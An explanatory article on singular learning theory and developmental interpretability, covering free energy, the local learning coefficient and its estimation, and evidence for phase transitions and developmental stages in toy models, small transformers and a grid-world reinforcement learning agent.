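# Free energy, phase transitions and susceptibility: ideas from statistical physics in singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

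## Training as thermodynamics: free energy and what it measures

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in statistical models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe developed it from about 2001 using algebraic geometry, but much of its vocabulary comes from statistical physics, including free energy, temperature and phase transition. A group of AI safety researchers now applies the theory to neural networks and uses the same vocabulary. Some of the borrowed terms stand for exactly the same formulas as in physics, others rest on experiments, and a few are closer to metaphors.

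The group formed around Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In October 2023 Jesse Hoogland and others launched Timaeus, a small research organisation, to pursue an agenda that Murfet had laid out, which they called developmental interpretability. The aim was to understand a trained network by studying how its internal structure forms during training, and they initially bet that phase transitions organise this process. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and two Timaeus colleagues joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in founding a larger nonprofit, Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers moved there too. Resolution has since announced a grant of up to $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving.

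Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for a thermodynamics of learning by comparing AI to early steam engines. The talk begins with a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817. Engineers had improved steam engines by tinkering, with little idea of why higher pressures gave more work or when a boiler would burst. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The theory came later, first as thermodynamics and then as statistical physics. Hoogland thinks AI is at the same stage as steam engineering was at the time of the committee, and compares guardrails to safety valves and dangerous-capability tests to pressure tests. Developers can predict that a bigger model will do better overall, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities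 it will have.

Hoogland takes the comparison further. Classical mechanics had no account of heat until physicists replaced energy with free energy, which trades off energy against entropy. The puzzle in deep learning is why networks with billions of parameters generalise to new data, when classical statistics predicts that they will only memorise their training data. Hoogland's answer has the same form, a "free loss" that trades off loss against complexity. The history is a decent argument for funding theorists, but only the formulas can give a reason to expect their theory to resemble thermodynamics.

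### Loss, training and the posterior

The vector w contains all d parameters of a network. The loss L_n(w) measures how badly the network does on n training examples. Here it is the negative log probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the distribution the examples are drawn from.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves a single w. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples, computes a direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and shifts w slightly that way.

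A Bayesian learner never commits to a single w. It starts with a prior φ(w), a weight on every possible parameter setting, and multiplies each weight by the probability which that setting gives to the data. Over n examples this factor comes to exp(−nL_n(w)). Dividing by the total weight Z gives the posterior:

p(w | data) = exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) / Z

Nobody trains a large network this way, because Z is an integral over every possible setting of its weights. SLT is a theory of the posterior, which is an idealisation of training.

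### The dictionary

Under the Boltzmann distribution, a physical system at temperature T occupies a state w with probability proportional to exp(−E(w)/T), where E is the energy. Replacing the energy with the loss and the temperature with 1/n gives the posterior.

| Statistical physics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Parameters w |
| Energy E(w) | Loss L_n(w) |
| Inverse temperature 1/T | Sample size n |
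| Density of states | Prior φ(w) |
| Frozen-in disorder, such as random couplings in a magnet | Training data |
| Boltzmann distribution | Posterior |
| Partition function Z | Marginal likelihood Z |
| Free energy divided by temperature | −log Z |

Sample size can be thought of as inverse temperature. When there are few examples, the temperature is high and the posterior spreads over many parameter settings that fit about equally well. As the number of examples grows, the temperature falls and the posterior concentrates near the lowest loss. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, treats a learning machine as a physical system whose interactions are random because the data are random, and writes that mathematically "there is no need to distinguish" statistical mechanics from learning theory.

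The correspondence is older than its use in AI safety. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, trace it to the physicists Edwin Jaynes and Vijay Balasubramanian, among others. Their own contribution was to take the standard derivatives of the free energy and interpret the resulting average energy, heat capacity and entropy for a statistical model. They worked in physics at the University of Washington, outside the SLT community, but they drew on SLT for singular models, taking the behaviour of Z from Watanabe.

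Definitions of free energy differ by a factor of the temperature T, which causes confusion. Physicists define it as −T log Z, and LaMont and Wiggins keep the factor T, which in their case means dividing by the sample size. The SLT literature mostly drops it and writes F = −log Z, so the free energy is the negative log marginal likelihood. The choice doesn't affect comparisons between regions of parameter space at the same sample size.

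Free energy is mainly used to compare regions of parameter space. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral Z restricted to that region. The posterior assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. A region can have low free energy because it contains a very good parameter setting, or because it contains an enormous number of fairly good ones.

### Watanabe's formula

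How the two routes trade off is the subject of SLT's central theorem. For a region around a local minimum w* of the population loss, as n grows without limit,

F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The first term is the loss at the best point, multiplied by the number of examples. The second is a penalty for complexity, and its coefficient λ, the learning coefficient, is small when many nearby settings do almost as well as w*. The third is a minor correction that depends on the integer m, the multiplicity, and vanishes when m = 1. The O(1) term covers whatever stays bounded, including the effect of the prior, as long as the prior gives w* some weight.

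The first term grows much faster than the second. Increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million multiplies the first by a thousand, for a given loss, but only doubles the second, because log n rises from 6.9 to 13.8. With limited data, a simpler region can therefore have lower free energy despite a somewhat higher loss, but with enough data the region with lower loss has the lower free energy.

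In a classical model, where the loss has a single minimum shaped like a quadratic bowl, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for model selection. Neural networks, however, have flat directions, along which the parameters change but the loss does not, and these make λ smaller than d/2. Earlier writers who used free energy to explain why training tends to find wide minima still approximated the loss as a quadratic bowl. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out that those writers' measure of flatness, the logarithm of the determinant of the loss's second derivatives, is undefined if any direction is perfectly flat.

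The theorem requires that the loss be an analytic function (one that a power series describes around each point), that w* be at least as degenerate as any equally good point near it, and that the random variation in the log-likelihood be limited near the minimum. The last condition holds whenever the model can reproduce the data source exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

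In SLT, the number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays fixed, so the temperature falls, whereas the thermodynamic limit in physics sends the number of particles to infinity. Watanabe doubts that layered networks have a counterpart to the thermodynamic limit, because their parts are too unlike one another. Researchers disagree about whether real training sets are large enough for the formula to apply.

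### The learning coefficient as a heat capacity

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the λ of the region around one particular w*, and it can be defined without Bayesian machinery. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose population loss exceeds that of w* by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, times a power of log(1/ε) when m is greater than 1, and the LLC is the exponent λ.

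Two losses with a single parameter show how it works, both with their minimum at zero.

- For the loss w², the settings within tolerance run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2). The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For the loss w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). The volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. The quartic basin is flatter at the bottom and keeps more of its volume as the tolerance tightens. Halving an already small tolerance means it takes λ more bits to specify the parameters. Unlike many measures of flatness, the exponent λ doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

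The same exponent fixes the energy. If V(ε) goes as ε^λ, then the volume of settings with excess loss close to ε goes as ε^(λ−1), and the Boltzmann factor weights them by exp(−nε). The mean excess loss is then

∫ ε · ε^(λ−1) exp(−nε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) exp(−nε) dε = λ/n

Since the temperature T is 1/n, the mean excess energy is λT. Heat capacity is the rate at which mean energy rises with temperature, so here it is λ. For the loss w², the mean energy is T/2, the classical equipartition value for a quadratic degree of freedom. For w⁴ it is T/4, as for a physical particle in a quartic well. This calculation uses the population loss and a flat prior, and a multiplicity above 1 adds corrections that shrink slowly as T falls. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes λ as a low-temperature specific heat.

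LaMont and Wiggins call this quantity the learning capacity. They computed it for a small singular model of the lifetimes in a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The model has three free parameters, so equipartition predicts a learning capacity of 1.5. With 100 observations and equal amounts of both species, the computed value was 1.5. When one species was absent, so that its decay rate had no effect on the data, the value fell to 0.61, not far from the 0.5 that equipartition predicts for a model with one parameter.

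A low LLC means that a function is simple relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, using w⁸ as the mixing weight. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The table is more complicated by ordinary standards, but it is easier for this model to reach. They suspect, but have not proved, that real networks are less prone to this mismatch.

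### Measuring it in a trained network

Exact values of λ are known for very few models, so researchers estimate it, and their method amounts to measuring a heat capacity. They start a random walk at the trained parameters w*. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, adds Gaussian noise, and includes a spring-like pull back towards w*. The procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which imitates the jostling of a particle in a warm fluid. Averaging the loss over the walk gives the estimate:

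λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average of L_n over the walk − L_n(w*))

This is the mean excess energy divided by the temperature. The walk's temperature is (log n)/n and the posterior's is 1/n, so with a million examples the walk is about fourteen times hotter. Watanabe had shown that at the walk's temperature, the average of nL_n matches the free energy in its two leading terms.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, but in practice it is wherever training stopped. The pull must be weak enough for the walk to explore the whole basin and strong enough to keep it out of the next one, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains when setting the pull's strength. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the pull leaves λ unchanged. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*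 (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls the pull "ad-hoc" and objects that the walk needs many passes through the data to settle.

Using small batches makes the sampler computationally practical but removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the existing convergence proofs assume a gradient that grows no faster than linearly with distance. This assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which apply a series of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. For such landscapes, there are proofs that the full-batch version of the algorithm diverges.

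The sampler still seems to work locally. Deep linear networks are the most realistic case with known values of λ, and Furman and Lau recovered those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Strictly, the known value was the smallest λ over all the global minima, while they measured λ at one randomly chosen minimum and expected the two to be close. In a small nonlinear network, the sampler also agreed almost exactly with a slower full-batch method. Hitchcock and Hoogland later built a benchmark with known coefficients at points of differing degeneracy within one network. Of the five samplers they compared, a variant of SGLD that rescales each parameter's steps did best. They regard explaining its success as an open theoretical problem.

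There is no true value of the local learning coefficient (LLC) to check estimates against in ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between similar models. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy.

### Three grades of correspondence

The terms borrowed from physics fall into three grades. An exact identity is the same formula with its symbols renamed, so any theorem about one side also holds for the other. A tested conjecture is a claim that could be false and that someone has checked by experiment, and it deserves as much confidence as the experiment supports. A loose comparison, such as the steam-engine argument, shares a word or a general shape with the physics but makes no definite predictions.

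The correspondence with thermodynamics is exact for the posterior but not for SGD. SGD moves a single point instead of sampling from a distribution. Its noise comes from the choice of batches and need not resemble thermal noise. In a run on a fixed dataset, the sample size never changes, so the run has no obvious cooling. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC's role in steering learning has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, and that they suspect it carries over to SGD. Hoogland likewise presents the Bayesian learner as an imperfect model of SGD whose predictions need checking against real networks.

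The physics and AI institute IAIFI describes a competing way to map thermodynamics onto training. This framework, Neural Thermodynamic Laws, starts from a specific model of the loss landscape and derives temperature, entropy and heat capacity for the training of language models. Temperature corresponds to the learning rate, the size of SGD's steps, rather than to the number of examples.

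## Phase transitions in the posterior and in a training run

Physicists call an abrupt change in the state of a large system, such as boiling or melting, a phase transition, and classify these transitions by how the free energy behaves. In a first-order transition, a first derivative of the free energy jumps. *Phase Transitions*, a page of physics notes from the University of Mississippi, gives the example of boiling water. Its volume jumps, it absorbs latent heat, and liquid and vapour can coexist. In a second-order transition, there is no latent heat or coexistence of phases, and the first derivatives stay continuous while a second derivative jumps or diverges. For example, a magnet loses its magnetisation smoothly as it warms to a certain temperature, but its susceptibility, the rate at which the magnetisation responds to an outside field, diverges there.

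Physicists call the behaviour near a second-order transition critical phenomena. As the temperature approaches the transition, fluctuations become correlated over longer and longer distances, so order appears across the whole sample even though each atom interacts only with its neighbours. Several measurable quantities diverge as powers of the difference between the temperature and the transition temperature. Materials with different microscopic physics can have the same exponents, and physicists group those that do into universality classes.

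Strictly, a phase transition cannot happen in a finite system. The partition function of finitely many particles is a sum of smooth exponentials, so the free energy is smooth too. The physicist Leo Kadanoff emphasises in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) that phase transitions are "solely a property of infinite systems". A kettle of water holds about 10^25 molecules, so many that the smoothing of its transition is too slight to measure.

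The word "critical" has three unrelated meanings here. A critical point of the loss is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, and a network's loss can have such points whether or not its training resembles anything in thermodynamics. A critical sample size is the number of examples at which one region of parameter space overtakes another in posterior weight. A thermodynamic critical point is where a second-order transition happens, such as the temperature and pressure at which water and steam become indistinguishable.

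### The 2023 case for phase transitions

In July 2023, Hoogland, Murfet and two colleagues set out an agenda for developmental interpretability centred on phase transitions. They argued that transitions exist, citing sudden changes during the training of language models and of a toy autoencoder. They also argued that transitions are easy to find, because a second-order transition makes macroscopic quantities diverge and creates large-scale order, which in a network would mean circuits. They hoped that transitions would be universal. If networks fall into universality classes as materials do, a structure found in one network should appear in others. They thought that enough of what a network learns arrives in transitions to organise the study of the rest. A developer who could detect transitions would know when to inspect a model, and could stop training if a dangerous capability was forming.

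They acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that a run of SGD is the path of a single particle through parameter space, and physics has no phase transitions of a single particle. They still conjectured that most of the changes during training that deep learning researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in the sense of SLT.

The physics they appealed to also applies to a different kind of transition from the one SLT describes. Diverging quantities and universality classes are characteristic of second-order transitions. In the SLT transition, the posterior shifts from one region to another. Murfet classes this as first-order, as does *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). First-order transitions have jumps, which do make them easy to spot, but in general they have no diverging correlation length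 and no universality classes. The same structures may well recur across networks, but the theory of critical phenomena gives no reason to expect it.

Murfet says that sudden changes within a training run belong to the theory of dynamical systems, or possibly to catastrophe theory. Catastrophe theory, developed by the mathematician René Thom, studies how the critical points of a smooth function merge, split and vanish as the function changes. In a run on a fixed dataset the function stays the same, so the part of the theory that still applies is mainly the principle that critical points organise the motion around them.

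### Two free energies that cross

The transition in the posterior follows from the free energy formula in a few lines. Take two regions α and β, each around its own critical point of the loss. Without the log log term, each has free energy

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

where c stands for the bounded O(1) term. Write ΔL for the loss of β minus the loss of α, and likewise for λ and c. The two free energies are equal when

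n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

If β has lower loss and higher λ, and the constants are equal, the condition becomes n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|. The left side grows with n once n passes 3, so there is a single critical sample size in that range. The simpler region α has more posterior weight below that size, and the more accurate region β has more above it. If β has lower loss, lower λ and a lower constant, the curves never cross, so there is no transition.

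With n as the inverse temperature, this looks like a first-order transition. The derivative of −log Z with respect to inverse temperature is the average loss. At the crossing, the two regions coexist with equal weight, and the average loss falls from its value in α to its value in β. This drop corresponds to latent heat. However, there is no infinite system here, so the combined free energy of the two regions is a smooth function of n. It has a kink only when approximated by the smaller of the two regions' free energies.

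### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on a network small enough to work out by hand. Researchers at Anthropic had devised this network to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It receives six numbers, only one of them non-zero at a time, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its 18 parameters consist of 12 weights and 6 biases.

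The weights assign each input a vector in the plane. At the critical points that matter here, the vectors of the represented inputs point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. For these shapes, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small move changes the loss. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions and gives λ = 8.5. The pentagon can also be rotated, and its unused vector and the corresponding bias can vary without changing the loss. These add three free parameters, so 14 directions remain and λ = 7.

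| Critical point | Loss | λ | Contribution of the prior to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. With only those two terms, the free energies are equal when n / log n is 73, which happens at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues predict 601 because they also include a constant term from the prior, a standard normal distribution that penalises a parameter setting by half its squared length. The hexagon has more arrows than the pentagon, and longer ones, so its penalty is larger by 2.75, and offsetting that takes another 156 examples. The prediction leaves out any other difference between the bounded terms, which Chen and colleagues say researchers do not understand well.

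They then sampled the posterior directly, with ten datasets at each sample size, and sorted the samples by the number of corners and of positive biases. The posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against giving much weight to any agreement with the prediction there.

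The match depends on how the loss is normalised. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood with a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but their loss values omit it. Including it halves the loss difference and moves the predicted crossing to about 1,010 examples using only the leading terms, or 1,320 with the prior added. Either the sampler used the squared error without the half, or the neglected terms happen to compensate for the discrepancy. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons, and somewhat weaker evidence that the formula correctly predicts the sample size at which it switches.

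The switch is also gradual. The formula gives odds of ten to one for the pentagon at about 470 examples and ten to one for the hexagon at about 730. The relative width of a transition shrinks as the gap in λ grows, so a transition between two regions whose λ differed by hundreds would be far sharper. A large number of particles has a similar effect in physics.

### Transitions during training

Chen and colleagues call a training run's move from one critical point of the loss to another a dynamical transition. To look for these transitions, they trained the same toy network by SGD on 1,000 examples. Some experiments started from a slightly perturbed square, a high-loss arrangement that made transitions easier to observe. Another set started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at a sample size of 100. The runs settled on plateaus whose losses matched those of the polygons in their catalogue.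 In a batch of 30 random seeds, only seven runs had a transition.

When a run jumped, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, a pattern called opposing staircases. With fixed sampler settings, the LLC estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, but the estimates were still in the right order. Squares became more complex in steps, and some turned into pentagons.

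From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for every dynamical transition in neural network training there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions at some sample size. Since a dynamical transition lowers the loss, the main requirement for a corresponding Bayesian transition is that the LLC rises.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that every phase transition in the posterior also appears in training, and the toy model provides a counterexample. Chen and colleagues confirmed the pentagon-to-hexagon transition by sampling, but it never appeared in an SGD run. At 1,000 examples the formula gives the hexagon odds of about 1,700 to one over the pentagon, yet runs that reached a pentagon did not go on to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Supercooled water behaves in much the same way, staying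 liquid below its freezing point because nothing has triggered the formation of ice.

For the transitions that SGD did make, Chen and colleagues inferred the Bayesian antecedents from free energy curves, which they plotted using the known losses, the prior terms and, for most of the shapes, estimated LLCs. Six of the eight observed transitions appear to have an antecedent. They call the other two, both between highly degenerate squares, inconclusive because the crossings would occur at such small sample sizes that a slight error in λ or the constants could remove them. Watanabe's theorem also does not strictly apply at the squares, where seven of the eight transitions start, because the loss is not analytic there.

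The remaining transition is from a pentagon to the pentagon with a positive sixth bias. The λ values for this transition are exact. With the values in the table, the two free energies cross at about 1,600 examples, by which point the hexagon holds nearly all the posterior. The SGD runs had only 1,000 examples, where the formula still gives odds of about 30 to one in favour of the plain pentagon. Unless the neglected terms reverse this, SGD moved to a region of higher free energy. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the curves cross somewhere and so can't be used to predict when, or even whether, a given run will jump.

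A rising LLC doesn't single out the Bayesian explanation either. Chen and colleagues review earlier work on deep linear networks, in which gradient descent moves from saddle to saddle and the solution grows more complex, with no posterior involved. A sequence of transitions gives a more specific test. If the order in training time matches the order in sample size, each successive transition should reduce the loss by less per unit of λ. The toy model fits this prediction. For example, the reduction per unit is about 0.018 in the transition from square to pentagon and about 0.005 in the next, to the pentagon with a positive bias.

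No general theorem links phase transitions in the posterior to those in a training run. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little a priori reason to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions, although evidence is growing that it does.

Some of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to this setting, with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, in place of the loss. Their agent is a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training typically passed through three strategies:

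- The mouse moves up or left at random, with an average LLC of 28.
- It heads for the corner and collects the cheese if that lies on the way, with an average LLC of 126.
- It goes straight to the cheese, with an average LLC of 329.

The averages come from 25 runs. The LLC rose quickly at each change of strategy, as the antecedent hypothesis requires. If a run stopped at the middle strategy, the agent would seek the corner instead of the cheese, which AI safety researchers would call goal misgeneralisation. With some other settings, training skipped the middle strategy. Reinforcement learning suits the theory better than training on a fixed dataset does, because the agent keeps gathering new experience and so the sample size grows during training. Still, Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relation between the posterior and SGD as an open challenge.

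### Grokking and the waiting time

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before its accuracy on that data rises abruptly, while its training accuracy hardly changes. The standard example is addition modulo a prime, where the network first memorises the sums it has seen and later learns a rule that covers the rest.

The LLC can also fall as a network learns. Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorising region to a simpler generalising one. The evidence for the drop comes from these measurements rather than from their formulas, which for 1,024 hidden units give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for memorising and 81,000 for a generic generalising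 solution. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising figure was calculated with the hidden layer frozen.

If the generalising region has a lower LLC and no higher loss, the leading terms give it lower free energy at every sample size. These terms therefore give no critical sample size, and the transition has no Bayesian antecedent unless the constants produce one. Cullen and colleagues use SLT to address which region has more posterior weight, and attribute when the training run reaches that region to the dynamics of SGD on a fixed dataset.

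In chemistry, delays of this kind follow Arrhenius's law, under which the expected wait for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a similar hypothesis for networks, that the logarithm of the number of training steps between memorising and grokking is linear in the free energy difference between the two states.

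He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and analysed only the 168 that grokked. If some of the other 332 would have grokked later, the analysis omits the longest waits. The fitted line sloped downwards, as he expected, but the fit was poor. He then trained 60 of the toy autoencoders and counted the steps between successive drops in the loss. The fitted line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when he used a cruder method to detect the drops. He judged this second experiment inconclusive.

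The signs are a problem in both experiments. Lakkapragada defines the free energy difference as the earlier value minus the later one and multiplies it by an effective inverse temperature in the exponent. If that temperature is positive, his formula implies an upward slope, the opposite of what he counts as support. The experiments also differ from Arrhenius's law, in which the wait depends on the barrier between two states, so two reactions with the same start and end energies can take very different times. Lakkapragada measured only the start and end states, and he lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

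## From phase transitions to developmental stages in transformers

In the toy autoencoder, a training run stayed near one critical point of the loss and then jumped to another. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, don't train this way. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post by the researchers who first applied these methods to transformers, acknowledges that a language model's loss does not have a series of plateaus and that its gradients never get close to zero. A dynamical transition is a move from one plateau to another, so the researchers needed a weaker concept for transformers.

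In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for plateaus in the estimated LLC instead of in the loss. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints during training, treated each plateau as a milestone, and called the stretch between two milestones a developmental stage. The toy model had long rests between brief transitions, whereas a transformer changes through nearly all of its training, with only brief pauses. The vocabulary also moved from physics towards biology. The "landscape" in the title is Conrad Waddington's image of a developing cell moving downhill to its adult form.

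The new definition has little theory behind it. The LLC is a property of a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The post calls this step a "slight sleight of hand". The working hypothesis is that at a milestone, part of the network is at a critical point for part of the data. The 2025 revision, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, states that the general connection between the Bayesian process and stages in deep learning remains to be understood, and that changes in larger models are likely to be more gradual than in the toy model. Stages are therefore related to Bayesian phase transitions only by analogy, but experiments can test whether the plateaus mark real changes in the network.

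Other claims also softened between versions. In the first, the researchers conjectured that the large-scale course of development would stay simple even in much bigger models. The same six authors titled a workshop version *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, whereas the 2025 title only joins degeneracy and development with "and". In the 2025 version, they describe the evidence for a link between the two as suggestive, leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and present the two models as case studies that may not generalise.

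### Two small transformers

The first model was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It had attention heads, which let a transformer draw on earlier tokens, but lacked the feedforward layers of a full transformer.

The second model had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. Each prompt contained noisy numerical examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the answer for a new input. The rule changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to work it out from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

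To find the plateaus, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "nearly zero", but once these were fixed, the procedure needed no human judgement. It divided each run into five stages. The changes in loss and LLC below are from Hoogland and colleagues' first version, for one run of each model.

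| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams) |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed |
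| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spread to earlier layers |
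| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change found |

By the end of its first stage, the language model's predictions were close to those of a table of bigram frequencies. Deleting its information about token positions made almost no difference up to that point, but then began to make its predictions worse. This makes sense because a model needs to know the order of tokens to learn longer sequences.

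The third and fourth stages produced an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. A previous-token head marks each token with the token that came before it, and an induction head then attends to the token whose mark matches the current token. After these stages, the model was better at completing the name "Dursley" in a passage from Harry Potter once the name had appeared.

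The heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to shared dimensions near the start of the second stage, thousands of steps before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in the heads' attention patterns.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change corresponding to the final stage of either model. In the language model, that stage took up two thirds of training, and the loss fell nearly as much as it had while the induction heads formed. The model was still improving, but neither the LLC plateaus nor the researchers' other measurements showed what had changed. The researchers expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages.

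The stages recurred when the researchers repeated training with five random seeds per model. All five language runs had the first four stages, though in three of them the procedure split the last stage in two. The regression runs all had the same five stages, with little variation.

The researchers also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures ordinary curvature. In the regression model, the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, for example, the curvature was falling while the LLC was still rising. Two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss curve, so in this model the LLC added more information to the loss curve than the Hessian did.

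### Stages in which the LLC falls

In mid-2023, Murfet predicted that training would include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He reasoned that a lower λ at the same loss means a lower free energy. He counts three such stages in the transformer experiments: the third stage of the language model and the third and fourth of the regression model.

The two regression stages fit well. Across them, the loss fell by 0.12, less than 5% of its total decline, while the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier rise. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapsing normalisation weights explain part of the LLC's fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other parameters. The model's behaviour did change in one respect, getting worse on unusually large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones.

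The language stage is a poor fit. The loss was not constant, and it fell faster than in the following stage, both per step and on a logarithmic scale. The LLC dropped by only 1.6 after rising by 49, and new heads were forming as it dropped. In a 2024 post, the researchers call this drop mysterious.

As with grokking, the leading terms of the free energy don't give a critical sample size for such a change, so they don't explain why a network would simplify late in training rather than early. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. The theory of deep linear networks doesn't provide one either, because networks in that theory only become more complex.

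A cleaner example comes from reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues trained their mouse in a grid with only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the mouse's regret exactly. Once the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, its behaviour and regret hardly changed, but the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run as the network reorganised how it represented that strategy.

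The mouse's regret also has real plateaus, so Elliott and colleagues went back to speaking of phases and phase transitions. Their version of the free energy formula is better justified for the final strategy than for the earlier ones. For an optimal policy, it requires that no route the agent could take earns more than the best expected reward from the same starting point, which is true, for example, when moves have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. At a suboptimal degenerate local minimum, a further condition on the variance of the regret estimates has to be checked separately. The theory has to apply to the intermediate strategies to explain why an agent lingers at them.

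Elliott and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others as evidence that the LLC rises in dynamical transitions. The study examines structures in regression transformers that form and later disappear.

### Many small changes at once

Some AI safety researchers doubt that stages like these will help much with larger models. One sceptic expects the interesting part of training to be a great many small changes across the network at once, which would look smooth when averaged together. To isolate one of them, a researcher would first have to divide the network into parts that change separately, and there may be no such division.

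The sceptic also has a simpler explanation for the stages that did appear. Many abilities depend on several components, and improving one component helps little until the others work. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as more of the components work, and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. The language model behaved like this, learning longer sequences once it could use positions and forming induction heads once it had the beginnings of previous-token heads. This explanation needs no posterior or free energy, and it accounts for the order of the language model's first four stages at least as well as SLT does, since nobody derived that order from the free energy formula. It explains less about the later regression stages, in which the network became simpler with little gain in performance.

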